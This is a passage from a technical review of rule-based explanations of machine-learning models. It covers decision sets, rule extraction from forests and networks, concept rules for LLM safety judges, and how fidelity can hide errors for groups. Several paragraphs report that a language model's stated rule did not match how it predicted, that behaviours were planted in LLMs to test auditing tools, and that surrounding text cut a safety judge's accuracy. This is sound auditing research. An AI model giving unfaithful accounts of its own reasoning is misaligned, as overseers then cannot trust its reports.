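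Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (*NeuroRule*, September 2026) show this effect in small neural networks trained on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They extracted rules with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and alters them over 200 generations, and favours those whose predictions match the network's most often. The network labelled real patients in one version of the experiment and invented patients in another, with each invented patient's features drawn at random between their lowest and highest values.

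Kodavanti and colleagues ran both versions with three different divisions of each dataset. On real test patients within the network's training range, the rules from invented patients were less accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the network being unreliable where it had little training data, since the rules now had to imitate it there too. The test measured accuracy on true labels, so these rules may well have matched the network's behaviour on the invented patients, though few real patients would ever trigger that behaviour.

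Real cases are the obvious choice for a bank that wants to describe how it treats its applicants. Invented cases make sense for someone who has the model but not the data, or who wants to know what the model would do with an unusual applicant.

### Decision sets for black boxes

Lakkaraju and colleagues called their 2017 adaptation of decision sets to black boxes BETA, and published a fuller version in 2019 as MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). Both methods produce two-level decision sets, in which an outer condition picks out a subgroup and inner rules describe how the black box behaves there. Part of BETA's explanation of a neural network that predicts depression reads:

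- If under 50 and male:
  - If past depression, no insomnia and no melancholy, then healthy.
  - If past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness, then depression.
- If at least 50 and not male:
  - If depression in the family, melancholy, tiredness and no insomnia, then depression.
  - If no depression in the family, no insomnia, no melancholy and no tiredness, then healthy.

A third group of rules applies to everyone else. An inner rule applies only when its outer condition also holds, so copying the outer condition into each inner rule would turn the explanation into an ordinary decision set. The two levels add no expressive power, but they avoid repetition and make subgroups easier to compare.

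To choose the rules, MUSE maximises a weighted score like the one from 2016, but it rewards agreement with the black box instead of with the true labels. If rule $i$ has outer condition $q_i$, inner condition $s_i$ and class $c_i$, and $b(x)$ is the black box's prediction, the penalty is

$$\text{disagreement} = \sum_{i} \left(\text{number of cases } x \text{ that satisfy } q_i \text{ and } s_i \text{ but have } b(x) \neq c_i\right)$$

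The other four terms reward high coverage and penalise overlap between rules, the total number of predicates, and features that appear at both levels. Disagreement counts a case once for every rule that gets it wrong and ignores cases that no rule covers, so it is not quite the opposite of fidelity. Uncovered cases all receive the class that the black box gives them most often.

MUSE also has three hard limits, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set in their experiments at 20 rules, seven predicates in any outer or inner condition, and five subgroups.

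The user can choose which features define the subgroups. For example, a doctor who wants to compare patients by exercise and smoking enters those two features, and MUSE considers only outer conditions that use them. The penalty on features that appear at both levels discourages the inner rules from using exercise and smoking again.

### What the 1/5 guarantee covers

The search begins with the best single rule. It then deletes rules, or swaps new ones in, for as long as this raises the score enough. It repeats this on the rules it has not yet used, four times in all, and keeps the best of the four results. The algorithm comes from a 2009 paper by Jon Lee and colleagues, and with $k$ limits it guarantees a share of the best possible score equal to

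$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + 1/k + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. For three limits this is about 0.19, which Lakkaraju and colleagues round to 1/5.

This is a share of the whole weighted score, not of fidelity, and large constants again dominate the score. With 1,000 cases, 50 combinations of up to four predicates for each level, and equal weights, the constants add up to about 6.25 billion. Rules can add at most 1,000 points, by covering every case, so an explanation with no rules scores more than 99.9999% of the maximum.

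The proof also has a gap, because Lee's guarantee requires every limit to be a matroid, and the limit of five subgroups is not one. In a matroid, if one permitted set of rules is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. Here, a set of five rules for five different subgroups is permitted, and so is a set of six rules that all describe a sixth subgroup, but adding any rule from the second set to the first produces six subgroups.

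The constants hinder the search less than they did in 2016, because the improvement MUSE requires shrinks with the fourth power of the number of candidates. In this example, a gain of one point is enough. The number of candidates is a bigger concern, since MUSE pairs every outer condition with every inner condition and every class. Fifty combinations and two classes give 5,000 candidates, compared with 100 for an ordinary decision set.

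### How well did MUSE do?

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on the bail and school records from 2016, and on the health records of about 33,000 people, some of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Their published results are for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data. They compared MUSE with ordinary interpretable decision sets and Bayesian decision lists, both trained on the network's predictions, and with a variant of LIME. LIME explains single predictions by fitting a simple model around each one, and the variant used small decision sets as these simple models.

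MUSE's advantage was its shorter rules. With an average of ten predicates per rule, it reached a fidelity of about 80%, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do the same. (In the 2017 paper, the figure for BETA in the same comparison is about 85%.) Ten predicates is still about three times the average in the medical decision set of 2016. For a given number of rules, MUSE was no more faithful than ordinary decision sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues define fidelity over "the data" without saying whether they held those cases out.

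MUSE and ordinary decision sets both covered 95% to 98% of cases, with an overlap of 1% to 2%. The tuning procedure required at least 95% coverage. BETA's printed example seems to have much lower coverage. A man under 50 who has never been depressed and has no symptoms satisfies none of its rules, including those for everyone else. Such men are surely not rare.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also simulated users with different interests by randomly choosing features 100 times. For comparison, they divided the data by those features and ran the older methods separately on each part. At equal fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than ordinary decision sets and 38% fewer than decision lists.

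In the user study, 33 people each saw an explanation from one of three methods and answered five questions. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether she was certain to be classified as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using customised explanations, in which the features mentioned in each question defined the subgroups.

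| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78.3 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 |

The differences in accuracy are small for a study of this size. If about 11 people saw each kind of explanation, each group gave about 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over ordinary decision sets is three answers. The differences in speed are larger and more convincing, although the paper gives no measure of their uncertainty. The customised explanations halved the time again, but the participants did not have to choose the features themselves, as a doctor would have to. BETA's paper reports the same numbers, so the two papers describe a single study.

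The researchers marked the answers against the explanation, so someone could answer all five questions correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the explanation does not match it.

The researchers dropped a planned test of MUSE against LIME because preliminary discussions suggested that people could hardly answer such questions with LIME. Instead, they asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use to answer these questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. Their preference concerns questions that suit MUSE and that LIME's explanations were not meant to answer.

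### Better candidates

BETA and MUSE still take their conditions from Apriori. Like Zhang and Gionis, Puri and colleagues object that common conditions may not help distinguish the classes. Their method, MAGIX, uses LIME to find conditions that mattered for individual predictions, then combines them into rules with a genetic algorithm. MAGIX therefore builds a global explanation from local ones, but each rule specifies which cases it applies to.

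Puri and colleagues tested how fidelity changes with the number of rules, using random forests of several hundred trees. For a forest that detects forged banknotes, one rule matched 32% of its predictions on test data, two rules matched 51%, five matched 72%, ten matched 95% and 20 matched 96%. For a forest that rates cars, fidelity fell slightly, from 90% with ten rules to 89% with 20. When several rules apply, MAGIX uses the one with the highest precision, so an added rule can override one that matched the forest's prediction.

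### Reading rules off the branches of a forest

Every path through a tree in a random forest is already a candidate rule, so an analyst who can see inside the forest only has to choose among them. A forest of $K$ trees, each with $h$ levels of questions, has up to $K \times 2^h$ such paths.

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, choose the rules with answer set programming. The user states the conditions a solution must meet, and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. Takemura and Inoue excluded, among others, rules with more than ten predicates and rules that covered less than 2% of cases, and asked for accurate rules with high coverage. Changing the goal means editing a line or two. When they asked for precision instead of accuracy, the rules for a boosted model of people's incomes went from less precise than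 the model to more precise.

The table shows their results for random forests on four of the 14 datasets. They compare their method with RuleFit, which keeps many of a forest's branches and combines them in a weighted sum.

| Dataset | Candidate rules | Rules chosen | Fidelity | RuleFit rules | RuleFit fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 8,180 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 358 | 0.94 |
| Credit in Taiwan | 15,976 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 110 | 0.98 |
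| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 23,254 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 175 | 0.94 |
| Votes in Congress | 2,555 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 301 | 0.97 |

The fidelity of 0.87 makes the one or two rules look like a better summary of the 240-tree forest than they are. The rules found only a third of the people for whom the forest predicted a high income. Takemura and Inoue's other figures imply that the forest predicts a high income for about 18% of people, so an explanation that predicted a low income for everybody would have a fidelity of about 0.82.

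The result for votes is worse. The chosen rule predicts "Democrat", and so does the default class, because most members in the data are Democrats. The explanation therefore gives practically everyone the same prediction. The published figures imply that this also happens with three other datasets.

Takemura and Inoue scored candidate rules against the true labels rather than the forest's predictions, and they suggest adding fidelity to the solver's objective. This would probably help, but a forest's prediction is a vote among hundreds of trees, and a rule taken from one branch of one tree captures only a small part of that vote. RuleFit imitates the vote much better but needs hundreds of rules.

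### Three extractions from 2026

Kodavanti and colleagues' NeuroRule produced very short rule sets once its genetic algorithm minimised the number of predicates as well as the disagreement with the network. In one breast cancer experiment, the average number of predicates fell from 73 to 1.9. The rules' accuracy on test patients from the network's training range rose from 0.938 to 0.961, close to the network's 0.979.

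The paper's tables give accuracy but not fidelity, although the range of possible fidelity can be worked out from the accuracies. In that experiment, the rules and the network must have agreed on between 94% and 98.2% of patients. In another breast cancer experiment, on patients with extreme feature values, the rules had an accuracy of 0.925 and the network only 0.759. Kodavanti and colleagues take this as evidence that short rules generalise better. Better generalisation would be a good reason to replace the network with the rules, but the rules are a poor explanation of the network, since the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients.

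The network may not have been necessary. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved equally concise rules directly from the true labels, accuracy within the training range differed by less than one percentage point in all nine comparisons.

Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, used a similar genetic algorithm, DEXiRE-EVO, on a much larger problem. They trained XGBoost on ten years of data about 50,718 Italian firms to predict which would go bankrupt in the following year. One of the extracted rule sets predicts default in two situations, and no default otherwise:

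- The firm is at least 9 but under 41 years old, and its retained earnings are below −8% of its assets.
- The firm is at least 9 years old, and its cash flow is at most 2% of its assets.

A banker could quickly check this rule set against experience. Its fidelity to XGBoost was 0.853, close to the average of 0.856 over all runs. Fabbretti and colleagues measured fidelity by balanced accuracy because only 1.4% of the yearly records precede a default. Balanced accuracy averages how often the rules agree with XGBoost when it predicts default and how often they agree when it doesn't, so rules that never predicted default would score only 0.5.

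Even so, rules that score 0.856 can produce many false alarms. Suppose XGBoost predicts default for 10% of records, and the rules match its prediction for 85.6% of those records and 85.6% of the rest. The rules then predict default for 21.5% of records, but XGBoost predicts default for only 40% of those.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules from graph networks, which classify items that are linked to each other. In its main examples, the items are scientific papers linked by citations, and the network predicts a paper's topic from its own words and those of papers up to two links away.

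Their method first finds an abductive explanation for each paper, which is a minimal set of words that fixes the prediction whatever happens to the other words. These sets are easy to compute for the simple networks they study, because each word adds a fixed amount to each topic's score. Suppose there are two topics, and the words in a paper add +4, +1, +1, −1 and −2 to the predicted topic's lead. If only the first word is fixed, the worst case is that both +1 words disappear and both negative words remain. The lead is then $4 - 1 - 2 = 1$, which is still positive, so the first word is enough by itself.

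The method then turns these explanations into predicates, such as "the word 'neural', in a paper one link away, is part of the explanation", and trains a decision tree on them to reproduce the network's predictions. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. Cavalcante and Rocha compared the result with LogicXGNN, an earlier rule extractor for graph networks.

| Dataset | Papers | Fidelity | Rules | Predicates per rule | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
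|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 90.7% | 77 | 8.1 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 83.5% | 72 | 9.5 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 99.9% | 31 | 4.2 | 69.7% | 153 |

The new rules are more faithful and far fewer, though 77 rules of eight predicates each are still a lot to read. They also have an advantage because their predicates already contain information about the answer, since whether a word is part of a paper's explanation depends on the topic that the network predicted. To apply these rules to a new paper, a reader would first have to run the network on it and compute the explanation of the prediction.

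## Can rules describe a large language model?

Most of the rules so far use features with a settled meaning, such as a firm's age. A large language model instead reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the meaning of each depends on the others. "Shoot" is a threat in one message and a photographer's request in another, so "contains the word 'shoot'" is a poor predicate. The output is also a problem, because a rule assigns a class, while a language model usually produces open-ended text.

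### Rules about the words themselves

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far rules about literal tokens can go. If a text ends in "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed those exact words in the model's training data. Another looks up what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog". Each rule gives the next token $t$ the probability

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of times the pattern occurs followed by } t}{\text{number of times the pattern occurs}}$$

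The best-fitting rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time when the model was trained on children's stories, and 68% of the time when it was trained on Wikipedia. However, there are several hundred such rules for seven tokens of context, and Nguyen chose the best one for each case after seeing the model's prediction, so a reader with a new sentence wouldn't know which rule to use. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description rather than an explanation.

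A language model's output is open-ended, but an analyst can apply a yes-or-no test to each response and write rules that predict the result. *RUBEN* (2026), which covers systems that give a language model documents to draw on, has the example "if the prompt contains documents 2 and 5, the response is malicious". These rules describe only the behaviour that the test checks for. If a second language model runs the test, randomness in either model may change the rules from one run to the next.

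A large language model can be asked for the rule behind its predictions, but the rule it states may not be the one it used. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model made predictions on 20 small datasets and stated its rule for each. The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of them. In four of those 14, the predictions were largely right, so the stated rule can hardly have produced them.

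### Concepts as predicates

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a message to a chatbot is harmful. This is a defined task with two classes. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains such judges using concepts as predicates. A concept is a short description, such as "culinary context", that a text can fit whatever its exact words.

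Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains individual verdicts. For example, the judge might wrongly classify "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

1. A second language model proposes concepts in favour of each verdict.
2. LIME finds the words that count most towards each verdict, here "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model acting as verifier discards any concept that these words do not support.
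4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful *because of* "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many such explanations into one graph. Each concept is a point, and links run from the concepts supporting a verdict to those against it. GloVE then repeatedly picks a group of similar concepts on the same side and has a language model suggest common labels. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts into it, and redirects their links to the merged point.

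Each remaining concept with links becomes a rule of the form "if this concept, despite those, then harmful". The rule applies if the text contains the first concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. A rule with three "despite" concepts is therefore equivalent to three ordinary rules with two predicates each. The wording can mislead because the rule "if weapon-making request, despite video game context, then harmful" does not apply to a plain request for help making a weapon, which needs a separate rule.

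### What the checks verify

The verifier in step 3 guards against concepts that the second model has made up. Gajcin and colleagues also write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are enough to flip the verdict, but the published algorithm never removes a concept from a text and runs the judge again. LIME does something similar with words. The evidence about the judge therefore concerns words, and the link from those words to concepts depends on a language model's output.

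FactReasoner checks only whether each concept merged into a label implies that label. "Cutting off heads" implies "violence", but much violence doesn't involve beheading, so a label that passes may also cover concepts that the judge treats differently. A vague label like "sensitive topic" would pass easily, since almost any concept on the harmful side implies it.

Removing FactReasoner lowered fidelity on six of seven datasets for the judge Granite Guardian. For another judge, LlamaGuard, fidelity fell on three, rose on two and stayed the same on two.

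### How faithful are GloVE's rules?

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which finds the words that matter for individual verdicts and trains a decision tree on them. The table gives the fidelity of each.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
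| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE beats GELPE on six of the seven datasets for Granite Guardian and ties with it on BeaverTails, but for LlamaGuard, GELPE equals or beats GloVE on six of the seven.

The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a competent judge gives nearly all of them the same verdict, and the single rule "everything is harmful" would agree with the judge almost every time. GELPE's 0.22 is much worse than guessing, since reversing every answer would give 0.78. Without FactReasoner, GloVE's fidelity for Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests dropped from 0.99 to 0. The rules must have contradicted the judge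 on every request, which is hard to explain unless the judge's verdicts were all the same.

The tables don't include a baseline that always gives the same verdict, but its fidelity can be roughly estimated from the other figures. For LlamaGuard on XSTest, GELPE has a fidelity of 0.63 but an F1 score of only 0.08, so almost all its agreement with the judge must be on one verdict, presumably "harmless". Always giving that verdict would yield a fidelity of at least 0.61, slightly above GloVE's 0.60. On BeaverTails, the same reasoning gives about 0.70, compared with GloVE's 0.73. GloVE's F1 scores are much higher than GELPE's on both datasets, so its rules find harmful verdicts that GELPE misses, but they also produce false alarms.

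Gajcin and colleagues also tested the rules' robustness by pasting unrelated text around the messages in OpenAIMod. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while that of the rules rose by four. Rules that explain a judge should change when its behaviour does, and these missed a serious weakness. Gajcin and colleagues nevertheless count the result in GloVE's favour, which would be right if the rules were meant as a filter.

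In a small user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues tried to predict the judge's verdicts on ten prompts. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those given GELPE's 58%, which was not a significant difference.

### Who decides whether a concept is present?

A language model used to detect a "genuine inquiry" in a message can be wrong, as can a model used to detect fingers in a photograph. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compared such detectors with one person's labels for the concepts "investigation" and "democracy" and found that the detectors agreed with the labels 92% of the time. At that rate, if a rule needs two concepts and the errors are independent, the detector gets both right in about 85% of cases. Accuracy would probably be lower for vaguer concepts.

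When a rule and the judge disagree, the fidelity score doesn't show whether the rule or the detector was wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier concept-based models for ignoring this uncertainty, and proposes a way to measure it and use it in training. Measuring it would not help with concepts that nearly restate the verdict, because a rule that predicts "harmful" from "harmful intent" still relies on another black box to decide what is harmful.

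In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) avoided detection errors by planting known rules in five GPT and Llama models. One instruction made a model give long explanations of topics that were uncommon and at least moderately positive. Each model had already rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties. These ratings determined when the instruction applied and also served as features for the rule learner.

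RuleSHAP, Sovrano's variant of RuleFit, ranked an exact match to the planted rule first in 57% of cases on average, compared with 31% for RuleFit. The figure was 40% for the hardest group, which included an instruction that applied at ratings of 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 or 4. The complete lists contained between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. An auditor could read the top few rules but would not know which were real.

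### Rules for parts of the network

Another approach is to write rules for the network's components. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the head's inputs and output into features. The activation of an output feature then depends on

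$$\text{share}_1 \times \text{value}_1 + \text{share}_2 \times \text{value}_2 + \dots$$

where a token's value is positive if it promotes the feature and negative if it suppresses it. Three kinds of rule follow from this sum.

A skip-gram rule describes a feature that an earlier token and the current one activate together. For example, one feature is active when "If" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "then".

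An absence rule describes a token that stops a feature from activating. For example, one feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. To use invented numbers, suppose "://" has an attention weight of 4 and a value of 1, and all other tokens together have a weight of 1 and a value of 0. The weighted average is $4/5 = 0.8$. If "twitter" adds a weight of 5 and a value of −0.5, the average falls to $(4 - 2.5)/10 = 0.15$. Someone who saw only the passages that activate the feature most would label it "web addresses" and miss the exception.

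The third kind is a counting rule. The activation of one feature tends to rise with the number of times "games" appears.

To find skip-gram rules for a feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest values and paired each with the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights in the network or by their measured effect on a small sample of text. They tested whether the top pairs distinguished the texts that activate the feature most from texts that don't activate it. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations. It also scored only skip-gram rules, although the researchers found absence rules in more than a quarter of features.

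Rules can also describe when a component matters. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and replaced single internal values with their averages. They call these values neurons, but the values are the outputs of a layer, not the neurons whose readability Cammarata and others dispute. For each value that had a strong effect, they looked for a rule that predicts which answers would change between right and wrong, using conditions such as "the result is between 175 and 200".

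In Qwen2-7B, 114 of the 135 values they located had a rule that predicted this well on new problems, compared with 12 of 40 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B and 115 of 310 in GPT-J. About half of the values across the three models had no good rule, at least with the predicates available.

The rules about concepts and the rules about components have almost opposite weaknesses. A reader can use GloVE's concept rules to try to predict a verdict, but they cover only that task and may not reflect what the judge computes. The attention rules describe components, so they can help a reader predict when one feature becomes active, but not what the model will write. A full set of attention rules would also be enormous. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone needs 1.44 million rules, which still leave out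 the feed-forward layers and how heads combine.

### Concepts read from inside the network

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for language models fine-tuned as classifiers. It translates the model's internal states into words from the model's vocabulary and treats each word as a predicate that is either active or not. It excludes words that name the task or the classes, and keeps the 16 words whose activity differs most between the classifier's predicted classes. It then learns either a rule that joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or", or a scorecard that adds up the weights of the active words.

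The table gives fidelity in percent on new texts for classifiers based on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The "literal words" column is for a scorecard based on 16 words that appear in the text.

| Task | Most common verdict | Literal words | Five-condition rule | Internal scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
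| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

These are strong results for such short rules, and the comparison with the most common verdict makes them easier to trust than GloVE's. The scorecard averages 88.8% over the six tasks, compared with 76.7% for a single internal word. It is weaker on the classifier's mistakes, where an auditor would need it most. In 281 cases where the classifier was wrong, the scorecard gave the same wrong verdict only 66.2% of the time.

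Results on three tasks suggest that the internal words do more than restate a verdict the network has already reached. Scorecards that used only layer 14 had a fidelity of 83% to 89%, while the verdict read directly from that layer matched the final one only 55% to 60% of the time. Gao and colleagues also deleted the words in the text where the most influential predicate was active. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did, by an average of 12 percentage points.

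However, the predicates are less readable than they look. On average, only 9.8% of activations occur in texts that contain the word the predicate is named after. For example, the predicate "amazing" is active at "soooo" in "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". Without the network, a person cannot tell from the rule and the text which predicates hold.

Gao and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model to predict the active words from the text, and applied the same scorecards to its output. Fidelity rose to 91.1%, although the small model got all 16 predicates right for only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained it to match the classifier's classifications, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the small model's predictions of the active words became less accurate.

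## How much fidelity is lost when an explanation is kept simple?

J-Miner's five-condition rules matched a spam classifier far better than a sarcasm classifier. How much fidelity an explanation loses therefore depends on both its length and whether this kind of explanation can express how the model behaves, as two small invented models show.

### Two models, two kinds of explanation

The first model multiplies two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is −1 or 1 with equal chance. A result of 1 means "approve" and −1 means "refuse". To draw the PD plot for $x_1$, an analyst sets $x_1$ to 1 for every case. Half of the cases have $x_2 = 1$ and get a prediction of 1, and the other half get −1, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at $x_1 = -1$. Both PD plots are flat, as if neither feature mattered, and the ALE plots are flat too. Yet four short rules describe the model exactly:

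- If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, then approve.
- If $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -1$, then approve.
- If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, then refuse.
- If $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, then refuse.

Making these rules any shorter would lose a lot of fidelity. With only one predicate per rule, an analyst can get at most three of the four combinations right, for a fidelity of 75%.

The second model approves a case if $x_1 + x_2$ is more than 1, where both features are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. At $x_1 = 0.7$ it approves the 70% of cases with $x_2$ above 0.3, so the PD curve has a height of 0.7. The height at any other value $v$ is likewise $v$, so both plots are straight lines from 0 to 1. They correctly show that a higher value of either feature makes approval more likely.

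Rules fit this model less well, because its boundary is diagonal. An analyst can cut the range of $x_1$ into $n$ strips of equal width and write one rule for each, with "refuse" as the default class. With five strips, the middle rule is "if $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is above 0.5, then approve". The model's own threshold for $x_2$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 across this strip, so the rule and the model disagree in two small triangles, one on each side of the middle. Each triangle is $1/(2n)$ wide and $1/(2n)$ high, and there are $2n$ of them in total:

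$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - 2n \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2n}\right)^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{4n}$$

Five rules give a fidelity of 0.95, 25 give 0.99 and 250 give 0.999.

A reader can turn a PD plot into predictions by adding the heights of the two curves, as in an additive model. For the second model, approving every case with a total above 1 reproduces all the model's decisions. For the first, the total is always 0, so the reader can only guess.

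| Model | Fidelity from adding the PD curves | Fidelity of rules |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | 50% | 100% with four rules |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | 100% | 95% with five rules, 99% with 25 |

A simple explanation loses little fidelity when it has the same form as the model, but a lot when it does not. An analyst who needs very many rules to explain a model should therefore try another form of explanation, or add a feature such as $x_1 + x_2$, before accepting a long list.

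*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a sum to minimise, the surrogate's error plus a weight $\lambda$ times its complexity. If complexity is the number of rules, the sum for the second model is

$$\frac{1}{4n} + \lambda n$$

which is smallest at $n = 1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$. An analyst who wants each extra rule to add at least one percentage point of fidelity sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 and gets five rules. To end up with 25, the analyst would have to accept extra rules for a gain of only 0.04 points each.

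Real models also differ in how faithfully a short explanation can describe them. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) approximated black boxes on five datasets using decision trees with at most three questions on any path, and so at most eight end points. Fidelity was 0.921 for a model that predicts people's incomes, and 0.983, 0.921, 0.905 and 0.767 for four models of credit risk. The highest figure may be largely due to how few borrowers in that dataset default. State and colleagues note that deeper trees would be more faithful but produce more complex rules. Interpretable decision sets showed a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. They were nearly as accurate as a random forest once the score no longer rewarded short rules.

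### What an average fidelity hides

Overall fidelity is an average over groups of cases, weighted by their size:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{share}_1 \times \text{fidelity}_1 + \text{share}_2 \times \text{fidelity}_2 + \dots$$

An explanation can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases and still have an overall fidelity of 0.99. More generally, if overall fidelity is $F$ and a group's share of cases is $p$, fidelity within the group can be as low as $1 - (1-F)/p$, or zero if that number is negative. An explanation with an overall fidelity of 0.95 could be wrong about half of a group that makes up 10% of cases.

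An experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* shows that a surrogate's overall score can be much higher than its score near the input it is meant to explain. For each of 50 inputs near a neural network's decision boundary, the experiment fitted a logistic regression to the network's predictions in the surrounding region. It then measured skill, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the network and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant prediction. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole region but only 0.258 close to the input being explained. Only about 4% of the test points fell that close, so the poor fit there hardly affected the overall score. These surrogates were local, but the same arithmetic applies to global ones.

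The groups that matter most to an auditor are groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-off group falls below the average:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{j}\,(\text{overall fidelity} - \text{fidelity in group } j)$$

They trained neural networks on four datasets and imitated each network with two global surrogates, an additive model and a small decision tree. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

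| Prediction | Groups | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the law student dataset shows a large gap. It is also the only dataset with more than two groups, and a small group's fidelity can be far below the average because the group has little effect on that average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority, so an auditor has to check every group.

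Measuring fidelity as agreement on classes can also hide a gap between groups when one class is rare. For a tree that imitated a logistic regression on the intensive care data, agreement differed between men and women by only 1.2 points. When Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by AUC, with the black box's predictions as the labels, the difference was 8.1 points. The tree agreed with the black box about most survivors of both sexes, and those cases dominate the agreement measure.

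To narrow the gaps between groups, Balagopalan and colleagues gave every group equal weight when training the surrogate by repeating cases from the smaller groups. The gaps for trees mostly remained, and in one case the gap grew substantially. Changing the black box had more effect. After they trained the law school network to treat racial groups more alike, the average difference in the tree's fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, although a difference of 7.0 points in AUC remained.

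A surrogate can mislead an audit for discrimination even if its fidelity is equal for every group. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. A surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of each group, but all its errors about men are wrong refusals and all its errors about women are wrong approvals. The surrogate then approves 55% of both groups, so the ten-point difference disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, if a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1, the surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors. An auditor who has the black box's predictions should therefore compare its approval rates directly.

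### Inputs outside the test

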